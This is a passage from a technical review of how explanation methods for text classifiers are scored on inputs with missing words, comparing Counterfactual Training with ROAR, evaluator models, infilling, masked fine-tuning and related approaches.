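$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_y q_y \ln \frac{q_y}{p_y}$$

The bias is zero when the classifier predicts each label equally often with and without missing words. If it labels 50% of complete reviews positive but 90% of reviews with missing words, the bias is 0.37.

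By this measure, training on ablated text works less well for a larger language model. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on medical exam questions in which each word had a 50% chance of being removed. Its bias afterwards was 0.170 on one set of questions and 0.152 on another. After the same treatment, image classifiers had a bias of between 0.0007 and 0.027, and classifiers for tables of patient data had a bias of about 0.006.

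They propose a fix that needs much less computation and leaves the model unchanged. It replaces the model's raw output scores $z$ for an ablated input with $Wz + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the complete input. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining did best on brain scans. A linear correction can't improve how the network processes an incomplete input, so where it works, part of the problem must have been a general lean towards one label, which can be corrected without Counterfactual Training.

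The bias measure is also flawed, because it can penalize an ideal classifier. When no evidence is left, the best guess is always the more common label. If 60% of complete texts are positive, an ideal classifier would label every empty text positive and have a bias of 0.51. A classifier that guessed at random in the right proportions would have a bias of zero, even though it ignored the text. Neither accuracy nor missingness bias alone shows that a classifier treats ablated text as it should.

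### Whether it helps in new domains

Training on text with missing words could help or hurt a classifier on out-of-domain text. It might help because a classifier that can't rely on any single word has to learn several clues, some of which may still work in a new source. But it might hurt because each fragment keeps its original label whatever words remain. If only the boilerplate of a hospital record remains, training rewards the classifier for predicting the diagnosis from the boilerplate. The ideal output for a fragment, $P(y \mid x_S)$, is the label's frequency in the original source given the remaining words, so it reflects that source's spurious correlations too.

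Hase and colleagues tested their models only on data from the same sources as the training texts. The closest later evidence is a small study by Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025), in *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*. They trained models to label each word in texts that mix Spanish and English by its language, while replacing random tokens with MASK. Then they tested the models on texts that mix Nepali and English, without further training. The scores below are F1, an accuracy-like measure with a maximum of 1, for different shares of masked tokens in training:

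| Model | None | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (a multilingual BERT) | 0.7385 | 0.7585 | 0.7325 | 0.6772 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.8186 | 0.8188 | 0.8232 | 0.8233 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.8024 | 0.8239 | 0.8320 | 0.8256 |

Light masking raised the scores of mBERT and TinyLlama by about two points. Heavy masking lowered mBERT's score by six points, but TinyLlama still scored higher than it did without masking. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models tolerate more masking, but this is hard to judge from three models without error bars. Unlike Counterfactual Training, their method has no separate supply of complete texts, which may explain the drops at 50% masking. A new language pair is also only roughly comparable to a new kind of review.

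Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, tested sentiment classifiers on kinds of review they had not been trained on. They first found the keywords that an ordinary BERT classifier gave the most attention. In training, they masked some of the keywords and had the network fill them in from the surrounding words. They also trained the classifier to give every label the same probability when about 90% of the other words were removed. Accuracy rose for all six pairs of training and test sources, by 0.7 to 12.5 points. The largest gain, from 67.6% to 80.0%, was for a classifier trained on food reviews and tested on film reviews.

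This is good evidence that some kinds of masking help in new domains, but it doesn't apply to Counterfactual Training, which trains the classifier to do nearly the opposite. Moon and colleagues teach the classifier to be undecided about a fragment that contains little besides "superb", whereas Hase and colleagues teach it to answer "positive". In the variant closest to Counterfactual Training, Moon and colleagues only added copies without the keywords under the original label. They report, without figures, that this did worse than having the network fill in the keywords, which leaves open whether it did better than no masking.

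Other ways of altering training texts have also had mixed results. *SSMBA* (2020) compares several on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI but drawn from many kinds of text. Its own method raised out-of-domain accuracy by 1.8%, the best alternative raised it by 0.3%, and the rest made little difference or lowered it.

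## What happens to explanation scores when the classifier is counterfactually trained?

If unfamiliar gaps in a text distort explanations, making the gaps familiar should change the explanations or their scores. One can test this by training a Standard model and a CT model on the same task and measuring how well each classifies texts with missing words, then explaining both models' predictions with the same methods and comparing the results. Since only the training differs, any systematic difference in the results must come from it.

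Hase and colleagues carried out most of this experiment, but not on a single set of models. They measured how much better CT models handle ablated text only on SNLI, then trained new classifiers on six datasets to compare explanation scores. It is reasonable to infer that the CT models for the other five datasets also handle ablated text better, but they did not measure this. They also compared only the scores, and do not report how often the two kinds of model lead to the same selection of words.

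For each dataset, they trained ten Standard and ten CT versions of BERT with different random seeds, using the attention mask to remove words. They explained predictions for 500 test texts per dataset. Explanation methods tend to do better with more computation, so each was limited to a fixed amount per explanation, typically 1,000 forward or backward passes through the network.

The main results cover LIME, Integrated Gradients and six other methods. One of the six, Anchors, looks for a set of words that nearly always yields the same prediction when other words change. The other five search for the selection of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Random Search tries random selections and keeps the best one. Gradient Search and Taylor Search use gradients to choose the next selection, and Ordered Search tries selections in an order based on LIME's scores. The last is Parallel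 Local Search (PLS), which Hase and colleagues recommend.

### How Parallel Local Search works

PLS starts from random selections and improves them by swapping words. To find the $k$ words that best preserve a prediction, it does the following:

```
for each of 10 runs:
    e = random selection of k words
    compute the sufficiency of e
    repeat 99 times:
        e' = e
        repeat:
            swap one word in e' for a word outside it
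        until no run has tried e' before
        compute the sufficiency of e'
        if e' scores better than e:
            e = e'
return the best selection from any run
```

Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "The plot wanders but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and PLS has to keep two words. One run might start with "plot" and "is", which give a confidence of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.50. Replacing "is" with "superb" raises the confidence to 0.83 and improves sufficiency to 0.07, so the run accepts the swap. Replacing "plot" with "wanders" lowers the confidence to 0.60, so the run rejects it. Replacing "plot" with "acting" raises the confidence to 0.88 and improves sufficiency to 0.02. A run can get stuck at a selection that no single swap improves, which is one reason to start from ten different selections.

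For comprehensiveness, PLS searches for the words whose removal lowers confidence the most. It runs separately for each share of words that an explanation may keep or remove.

The film-review extracts were short enough to check PLS against an exhaustive search. According to the supplement, PLS found the best possible sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best possible comprehensiveness. On the five other datasets, it had the best sufficiency with both kinds of model and the best comprehensiveness in nine of ten comparisons. It beat LIME on comprehensiveness by up to 20.8 points.

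### Why LIME often loses to random search

Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, probably because random search measures sufficiency while choosing words and LIME doesn't. LIME scores each word separately, then picks the highest-scoring words without testing them together. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", LIME may pick those two near-synonyms when it can select only two words. It can also miss a pair like "not bad", which means something different from either word alone.

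Short texts help random search too. There are only 276 ways to keep two tokens of a 24-token SNLI pair, so 1,000 tries can cover most of them. But there are about 3.7 billion ways to keep six tokens of a 120-token BoolQ passage.

The budget also favours search methods, which get 1,000 passes for each of the four shares, while LIME uses its 1,000 passes to produce one ranking of the words for all four. When Hase and colleagues cut the search budget to 250 passes per share, search methods still beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons. LIME won eight, seven of them on comprehensiveness for datasets with longer documents.

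### How the scores changed

These are the scores for random search, in points. Lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, Standard | Sufficiency, CT | Comprehensiveness, Standard | Comprehensiveness, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
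| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |
| SST-2 | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |

Comprehensiveness got worse with CT in 39 of the 40 comparisons in the main results (eight methods on every dataset except SST-2). The exception is Integrated Gradients on SNLI, where the score rose from 34.01 to 43.22.

Sufficiency results are much more mixed, with 22 pairs getting worse and 18 getting better, some by less than the margin of error. On SNLI, sufficiency got worse for every method except Integrated Gradients, which improved from 43.76 to 32.91. On BoolQ, it improved for all eight methods, including LIME, which went from 2.15 to −1.56. Hase and colleagues summarise both scores as "often much worse" for CT models, which is right for comprehensiveness but, for sufficiency, mainly describes SNLI. They also note that sufficiency under random search changed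 little on most other datasets.

### Do unfamiliar inputs make good scores easier to reach?

Hase and colleagues think that when ablated inputs are unfamiliar, it is easier to find a set of words that moves the classifier's confidence to nearly 1 or 0. Searches then return these extreme cases as good explanations.

Simple statistics make this plausible. Suppose 1,000 fragments of a text are equally informative, but accidents of training add random noise to the classifier's confidence on each, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the noise is independent and roughly bell-shaped, the highest of the 1,000 values will be about 16 points above the average. A search that keeps the highest-scoring fragment would then seem to have found a better explanation, when the difference is only noise. With less noise, this false gain would be smaller.

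The SNLI result fits this account. A sufficiency of −1.54 means that the Standard models were, on average, slightly more confident on the fragments found by random search than on the complete sentence pairs. These fragments contained at most about half of the tokens, and some contained only two. Two tokens are rarely enough to tell whether one sentence follows from another, so a classifier trained on fragments should be less certain, as the CT models were.

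The exhaustive search on SST-2 shows that the best possible scores were worse for counterfactually trained (CT) models. Sufficiency rose from −0.91 to 2.68, and comprehensiveness fell from 56.29 to 49.26. For short texts, then, the worse scores are not simply a result of the searches working less well on CT models.

Another suspicion is that Counterfactual Training makes a classifier less confident on complete texts. Both scores start from that confidence, so a fall would reduce comprehensiveness even if nothing changed on ablated texts. Subtracting one score from the other removes it:

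$$\text{comprehensiveness} - \text{sufficiency} = f(x_{\text{only selected}})_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{\text{without selected}})_{\hat{y}}$$

For random search, which makes a separate selection for each score, this difference is 10.7 to 22.2 points smaller with counterfactually trained models across the six datasets. On BoolQ, for instance, it falls from 56.36 to 34.13. So the models' responses to ablated texts must have changed, as Hase and colleagues' account requires.

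Their account could explain why Integrated Gradients often did better with CT models. This method does not test selections and keep the best, so it cannot benefit from fragments that happen to score well, and a model's erratic responses to gaps in the text would only lower its scores. Its sufficiency improved on all five datasets in the main results. This could also be because CT models are better at predicting from any fragment, and so stay more confident even on a badly chosen one.

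### Does the classifier depend on different words?

The bigger problem for Hase and colleagues' reading is that Counterfactual Training makes ablated inputs familiar but also produces a different classifier, which may rely on different words. Lower scores could accurately reflect that difference between the classifiers.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show how this can happen with a perfect explanation. They compare two simple models that add up four features, each equal to 1:

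$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

The weights are the true importance of each feature. Removing the features of $f_1$ from most to least important lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness averaged over the four steps is 0.75, compared with 0.90 for $f_2$. Sufficiency is also worse for $f_1$, at 0.50 against 0.35. Both explanations are exactly right, but $f_1$ scores worse because it spreads its reliance over more features. A classifier trained on texts with random gaps might well learn to do the same, since any one word may be missing.

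Redundant clues have a different effect. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs only one of two clues with a model that needs both. The best possible comprehensiveness is 0.6 for the first model and 0.925 for the second, because removing one of two interchangeable clues does not change the first model's output. The best possible sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.325 for the first and 0.65 for the second. Counterfactual Training rewards a classifier for predicting from whatever clues remain, which would push it towards needing only one. Comprehensiveness would then get worse and sufficiency better, as on BoolQ.

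With random search, comprehensiveness fell by 13.1 to 24.2 points on BoolQ, Evidence Inference, FEVER and MultiRC, but by only 2.7 on SNLI and 7.1 on SST-2. In the first four datasets, each input has a question or claim that Hase and colleagues always left intact. CT models therefore trained on many inputs with the full question or claim but only a small part of the document. They may have learned to rely more on the question or claim, in which case removing words from the document would matter less. These four datasets also have much longer texts, so the pattern doesn't prove this. A simple check would be to give both kinds of model the question or claim with an empty document.

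Similarly accurate classifiers can also get very different explanation scores without any counterfactual training, as Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) found in *Robust Infidelity*. They masked words from the most to the least important until the prediction changed, and gave higher scores when fewer words were needed. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate (F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7), but BERT's explanations scored 30.4 and RoBERTa's only 11.8. On 86% of the comments, RoBERTa's prediction never changed, however many words were masked. About nine in ten comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so Crothers and colleagues argue that RoBERTa's low score may reflect a strength.

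They also give an example of confidence changing oddly as words are masked. A sentiment classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 71.7%, but masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%, although the only word left was "words". A score that averages over such steps depends partly on which label the classifier tends to predict when almost every word is masked, and Counterfactual Training can change that tendency too.

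Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by the worst and best that any ordering of the words could achieve for that model and text:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

The tests covered twelve publicly available classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and two other small language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling the scores often changed which classifier appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed how explanation methods ranked for a single classifier.

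They list Hase and colleagues' paper as one of eleven whose findings may be misleading because the papers compare raw scores across models. They criticize this method but did not rerun the comparison between Standard and CT models.

The published SST-2 results allow only a rough version of the correction, because the lowest possible scores aren't available. LIME's comprehensiveness was 52.42 out of a possible 56.29 with Standard models and 45.75 out of 49.26 with CT models, or 93% of the maximum in both cases. LIME was therefore about equally good at finding the best words for both kinds of model, and its score fell because the maximum fell. That supports Edin and colleagues' warning against reading the lower score as a worse explanation. Rescaling can't explain why the maximum fell, because the limits themselves come from the classifier's responses to ablated texts. If lucky fragments inflate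 a Standard model's maximum, they will distort the rescaled score too.

### How much do random seeds change explanations?

Counterfactual Training is supposed to reduce the influence of the random seed on explanations. With ten seeds per condition, one could test this directly by explaining each Standard model's prediction on the same text, counting how many of the selected words the explanations share, and doing the same for the CT models. If the seed matters less after Counterfactual Training, the CT models' explanations should share more words.

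Hase and colleagues don't report such a test. Their results reflect differences between seeds only in the confidence intervals, which they calculated by repeatedly resampling both the models and the test texts. For comprehensiveness, these intervals are narrower with CT models in 39 of the 40 pairs, as one would expect if seeds had less influence. For LIME on MultiRC, the margin shrinks from ±4.84 to ±2.18 points. But the intervals mix differences between models with differences between texts, and smaller scores often vary less anyway. Two models can also get the same average score while relying on different words.

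Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained from different random starting weights could receive different explanations even though they behaved almost identically. This makes the concern about seeds more credible, but it does not show that Counterfactual Training fixes the problem.

### Searching for good scores

Hase and colleagues recommend PLS for explaining counterfactually trained models because it gets the best scores. But PLS does this by searching for explanations that score well. Its scores show that the search works, but we need other evidence to know whether the classifier relied on the words it finds.

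In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone would use LIME if sufficiency and comprehensiveness really measure an explanation's quality, since one could search directly for the words that score best. Their method builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. On film-review sentences it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, and ran slightly faster than LIME.

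They then checked whether their search had merely exploited the scores it optimised. The search beat LIME by 25.2% to 28.1% on the share of words that must be removed to change the prediction, a measure it had not optimised. It did worse than LIME, at 0.438 against 0.527, on how well the ranking matches the effect of removing each word on its own. They also shuffled the rankings slightly, because explanations that rely on unusual responses to particular fragments should then score much worse. The search-based scores dropped a little faster than the others but remained better. This suggests that such responses account for only a small part of the advantage, at least for that classifier.

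Zhou and Shah's most independent test used classifiers whose reasons they controlled. They gave film reviews random labels and then inserted or replaced words to match the labels, so that a classifier could only succeed by using those words. When the clue was a single inserted word, LIME and their search for high-scoring explanations both found it every time. When they inserted a whole sentence into the reviews of one class only, the search recovered 92% of the inserted words and LIME 84%. When they inserted different sentences for the two classes, LIME recovered 72% and the search 67%. The search thus found the true reasons about as well as LIME did, but its large lead on explanation scores mostly disappeared. All of these tests used ordinary training, so they don't show how the search performs on counterfactually trained models.

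An explanation can also score well without identifying everything the model relied on. The supplement discusses an objection from De Cao and colleagues, who consider a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" might return a single 8, even though the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the goal of the search rather than the use of search itself, and that one should first define what it means for a model to use a feature. This is a fair reply, but in making it they also concede that sufficiency doesn't capture everything people mean by "relied on".

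### Building a classifier to score well

A developer can also improve the scores without improving the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by adding a second BERT model that detects whether an input is a complete text, only the words selected by the explanation, or the text without those words. The original classifier still handles complete texts. The system outputs full confidence in the original label when the detector finds only the selected words, and no confidence in it when the detector finds the text without them, which makes both scores look excellent.

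On film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the system's accuracy on complete reviews. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the trick. Sufficiency changed little, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident, on average, when given only the selected words.

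This experiment shows that a classifier's responses to ablated texts can change a score enormously while its behaviour on complete texts, which is all that matters to an ordinary user, stays the same. Because that behaviour is held fixed, the experiment supports Hase and colleagues more strongly than their own comparison does. However, Hsia and colleagues created the effect on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how large it is in a Standard model trained without that aim.

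Counterfactual Training wouldn't stop a developer who wanted to cheat, either, because a detector can recognise a text with gaps whether or not the classifier was trained on such texts. Hsia and colleagues doubt that adding ablated inputs to the training distribution necessarily solves the underlying problem, and they conclude that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are unsuitable as benchmarks.

### Are CT models harder to explain?

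Hase and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to prefer a Standard model because its explanations score higher. In their view, a Standard model only seems easier to explain because its developers unintentionally influenced how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. The reason to choose a CT model is that its explanations depend more on what it learned from data, which remains true even when they score lower.

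The reply is convincing to the extent that lucky fragments caused the difference. If CT models instead rely on more words, or on words that can substitute for each other, they are harder to explain with a short list, which matters to a developer who needs short explanations. That developer would still have to weigh this drawback against the CT model's better performance on incomplete text, and could not treat the Standard model's higher scores as proof that its explanations were more faithful.

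## What other ways are there to score explanations on familiar inputs?

Researchers have other ways besides Counterfactual Training to avoid scoring explanations on unfamiliar text. Some have left the classifier unchanged and scored its explanations with a different model, or replaced the removed words so that the text still reads naturally. A few have also changed the training, in ways similar to Counterfactual Training.

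### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues responded to their finding about damaged images with RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They explain the original network's prediction for every training and test image, then replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each with an average colour. They train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. If an explanation method finds informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does when they replace the same number of random pixels.

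Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients failed this test on all three image collections. Without retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest seemed to lower accuracy a lot. After retraining, it lowered accuracy no more than random removal did, and usually less. Only methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, clearly beat random removal.

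Counterfactual Training removes words at random and produces one classifier, the same one that people use and explain. ROAR instead removes the features that the explanation selected, and it needs new networks for every explanation method and level of removal. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets, and none was the network whose predictions they had explained.

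They acknowledge that last problem, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the original network very likely used the removed pixels too. The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose the newsgroup classifier from the first section relies on "Posting" and an explanation correctly marks that word. A retrained classifier could use "God" instead and be just as accurate, so the explanation would get a poor ROAR score despite being faithful.

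The gaps can also reveal the label, because ROAR removes the parts of the input that the explanation method marks as important. If a method marked the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, a retrained classifier could learn the label from the position of the gap. Its accuracy would stay high even if the removed words had been the only real evidence.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness of ROAR through experiments on images. They altered finished explanations without using the model or the data, so the alterations couldn't add any information about the model. ROAR scores often improved anyway, which they attribute to a bias towards blurry explanations. The equivalent in text isn't obvious. It might be marking runs of neighbouring words, but their experiments don't test this.

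### A recursive version for text

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to fix its problem with redundant clues. For example, if ROAR masks "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it", a retrained classifier can still use "liked". So they mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, explain the *retrained* classifier's predictions, mask another 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should identify "liked" as important.

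They summarise the resulting accuracy curve in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU):

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the explanation's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and fully masked accuracy}}$$

If accuracy averages 80% over all levels of random masking and 70% when the explanation chooses which tokens to mask, and it is 50% when every token is masked, RACU is (80 − 70) / (80 − 50), or 33%. An explanation that does no better than random masking scores zero.

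The ranking of methods changed from task to task. For RoBERTa classifiers, Integrated Gradients scored higher than plain gradients on the short film reviews of SST-2 (32.9% against 26.1%), but lower on bAbI-2, a set of artificial reading-comprehension questions (42.0% against 57.8%). Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. They also doubt that Integrated Gradients is usually worth using, since it took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

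Recomputing the explanations helps with redundancy. In a set of patient records averaging over 2,000 tokens, gradients did better than random only when the explanations were recomputed. But the gaps left by masking can still leak the label, and the explanations in each round are for a different classifier. The procedure also requires many training runs: with nine levels of masking and five random seeds, testing one explanation method on one dataset takes 45. Madsen and colleagues expect that it will be difficult to apply to large language models.

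### A separate evaluator

An option that takes less compute is to train a single extra model and use it only to judge explanations. Jethani and colleagues proposed such an evaluator, EVAL-X, in 2021. Much like a CT model, it learns to predict labels from inputs with random parts missing, but a separate model makes the predictions being explained. Given the words an explanation selected, EVAL-X estimates how well they predict the label.

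This is useful against select-predict models that encode the label in their choice of words. Suppose such a model keeps only "the" for positive reviews and only "a" for negative ones. An evaluator trained on random fragments won't have learned this code. Since "the" is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the evaluator would give each label a probability near 0.5, which would reveal the code.

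The evaluator's independence is also a limitation, because it measures how informative the selected words are about the label, not how the original classifier used them. A good evaluator might give the word "Posting" a low score even if the classifier depended on it. EVAL-X is therefore better for catching encoded answers than for finding a particular classifier's mistakes.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

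Researchers can avoid extra training of the classifier by using a language model to fill each gap. Input Marginalization, a 2020 method, uses BERT's suggestions, much like the marginalising function that Hase and colleagues tested. A word's score is the difference between the classifier's output for the original text and its average output over the suggestions.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, show what happens when the language model guesses too well. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives the original word "stepping" a probability of about 0.98. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.95 with the original word and would be 0.05 with any other. The average over BERT's suggestions is

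$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932$$

The confidence appears to fall by only 0.018, although replacing the word with any other would lower it by 0.90. Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's final layer three times, and predictable words like this one still scored close to zero. If a score stays the same whatever the classifier does, it isn't faithful to the model, though it may be faithful to the data.

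Pham and colleagues also found that the way a test removes words can decide which explanation wins. They removed up to 20% of each text's words, from most to least important, and measured the area under the confidence curve. Lower is better. These are their results for a BERT classifier on SST-2:

| How the explanation method removes a word | Score when the test deletes words | Score when the test fills gaps with BERT |
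|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 0.4241 | 0.5065 |
| Averages over BERT's suggestions | 0.4732 | 0.4922 |

Each explanation method scored best on the test that removes words the same way the method does. Pham and colleagues argue that sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same bias in principle. If so, the bias also matters for CT models, because making gaps familiar to a model doesn't ensure a fair comparison between a method like Integrated Gradients, which removes no words, and one that searches for high-scoring gaps.

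They used ROAR as a more neutral test. After the top 10% of words were removed, retrained classifiers reached 74.59% accuracy when deletion had chosen the words and 76.22% when infilling had. The lower accuracy favours deletion (p = 0.037), but this was the only significant difference in six comparisons, and one result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in five if the comparisons were independent. Their abstract draws the safer conclusion that they found no evidence that infilling is better.

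Infilling improved LIME on several ROAR scores, although it didn't bring LIME closer to human highlights. It makes sense that infilling would help LIME more than methods that delete one word at a time. Deleting a single word rarely changes a classifier's prediction, so infilling has little to correct. LIME removes about half the words at a time, which leaves much stranger text.

### One model to use and to test

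*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* uses the method closest to Counterfactual Training, called masked fine-tuning. It leaves half the texts in each batch unmasked. For each of the others, it draws a masking rate $r$ between 0% and 100% and replaces each token with MASK with probability $r$. The same classifier is then used to make the real predictions and to test explanations, so the test doesn't depend on a substitute model.

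Unlike Counterfactual Training, masked fine-tuning also trains the model on texts with only a small share of words removed, which comprehensiveness requires, and on texts with every word removed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* describes the earlier method as supporting only "a fixed number of tokens", which isn't quite right, since Hase and colleagues draw from four shares of tokens. Masked fine-tuning improves on this by including every share in training. It also uses partly masked validation data to decide when to stop training.

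When every token in a text is masked, a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common label. Ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse than this baseline, but those trained with masking met it. Training with masking did not lower average performance on complete texts across 16 datasets. However, it took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two of the artificial tasks.

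With such a classifier, one can run the recursive test without retraining. The test masks the top tokens, recomputes the explanation with the same model, and continues. These are the RACU scores on SST-2, for versions of each method that either keep or ignore the difference between words that support a prediction and words that oppose it:

| Explanation method | Sign ignored (%) | Sign kept (%) |
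|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 23.5 | −12.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.3 | 105.6 |
| Masking one word at a time | 54.9 | 171.3 |
| Beam search for the best masking order | not applicable | 187.3 |

Scores can validly exceed 100%. The formula gives 100% to an explanation that immediately reduces accuracy to its fully masked level. If a method removes only the words that support a label, the opposing words remain and can push the classifier to the wrong answer, so accuracy falls below that level. Much of the gap between the columns therefore comes from whether an explanation can distinguish supporting words from opposing ones.

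The paper concludes that methods based on masking are the most faithful because the classifier now supports masking. The bias that Pham and colleagues found suggests another possible reason, which is that the test also works by masking. The beam search, introduced by Zhou and Shah, even optimises a score much like the one in the table. The results don't distinguish between these two reasons. They include no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, because masked text would be unfamiliar to an ordinary classifier and the paper considers the test invalid there. Plain gradients scored higher than under Recursive ROAR (40.4% against 26.1%), but both the classifier and the test had changed.

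### Fine-tuning a copy

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise for classifiers that already exist. They fine-tune a copy on inputs with a limited share $\beta$ of elements removed at random, and use the copy only to score explanations of the original. They also limit the test to removing at most the same share of each input. Suppose $\beta$ is 10% and an explanation selects 40 words of a 100-word review. If the test would normally remove a random half of the selection, it now removes 10 words instead of 20. The test repeats this with different random choices and averages how often the copy's answer goes from right to wrong.

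Unlike Counterfactual Training, this doesn't change the deployed classifier, and researchers can use one copy to score any number of explanation methods. But the copy may have learned to use different words during fine-tuning than the original did. The limit on removal also prevents the test from showing whether "superb" alone would be enough for the prediction if that requires removing the rest of the review.

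To test scoring methods, Zheng and colleagues took a reasonable explanation and added increasing amounts of noise, from 0% to 100%. A good scoring method should rank the noisier versions lower. In their tests of removing the important parts, a correlation of −1 means the ranking is correct and +1 means it is exactly reversed. For one type of explanation of an image network, ordinary removal got 0.81 and ROAR got 0.99, so both nearly reversed the correct order. F-Fidelity got −0.60, which is much closer to the correct ranking.

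The problem was nearly absent on text. For sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2, the average correlation was −1.00 with ordinary removal and −0.99 with F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text classifiers are often robust to missing words, and they recommend simpler removal scores for those that are. They suggest first testing a classifier's robustness by measuring how its accuracy changes as more of the input is masked.

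This is the best evidence against the worry that motivated Counterfactual Training, at least for comparing explanation methods, but the test is fairly easy. All the explanations came from the same method and differed only in the noise added to them, and the main text results are for LSTMs, an older type of network, not BERT. The scores also count only right and wrong answers, so they miss changes in confidence that don't change the answer. A removal score could pass this test and still reward a search for finding an odd fragment that the classifier responds to strongly.

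### Models that generate text

Language models can also act as classifiers by generating a label as their next word. For these, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replace important words with fluent alternatives instead of leaving gaps. They fine-tune a second language model, the editor, on texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked. The editor receives the masked text and its label and learns to produce the original. To test an explanation, they then:

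1. mask the 10% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest;
2. give the editor the masked text and the label that the classifier considered second most likely;
3. check whether the editor's new text changes the classifier's prediction;
4. if it doesn't, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

An explanation method scores well if the editor has to change few tokens. Unlike in Counterfactual Training, the classifier needs no training on text with gaps, and the edits are meant to change the label.

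The advantage is clearest for the off-the-shelf Gemma-2b, to which most masked sentences were unfamiliar. Across the three explanation methods in the main results, even hiding words from attention, the removal rule that Hase and colleagues favour, made 63% to 81% of SST-2 sentences unfamiliar to this model. With the editors' replacements, the range was 1% to 11%. The different editors also gave largely similar rankings of explanation methods for this model, whereas the other ways of removing words did not. For the fine-tuned Gemma-2b, all the ways of replacing words gave similar rankings, which fits Zheng and colleagues' result on text.

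The explanations themselves were less impressive. With the smallest editor, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, these are the average shares of SST-2 tokens that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had to mask, with 50% as the maximum:

| Explanation method | Fine-tuned Gemma-2b (%) | Off-the-shelf Gemma-2b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Erasing one word at a time | 35.5 | 40.8 |
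| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 44.8 |

On news topics, no method consistently beat random choice for the off-the-shelf model. Integrated Gradients may have done poorly partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh added up gradients at only five points, compared with 50 in the work on Recursive ROAR.

An editor can also change the prediction without touching the word the classifier relied on. If an explanation marks "is" in "the acting is superb", the editor can change it to "isn't", and the explanation gets credit for a word that may not have influenced the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts, and that generating replacements for long texts takes a lot of computation.

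### Choosing between them

The methods differ most in whether they test the classifier that someone actually wants to understand:

| Approach | Which model it tests | Can it score a single explanation? | Are the inputs familiar? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
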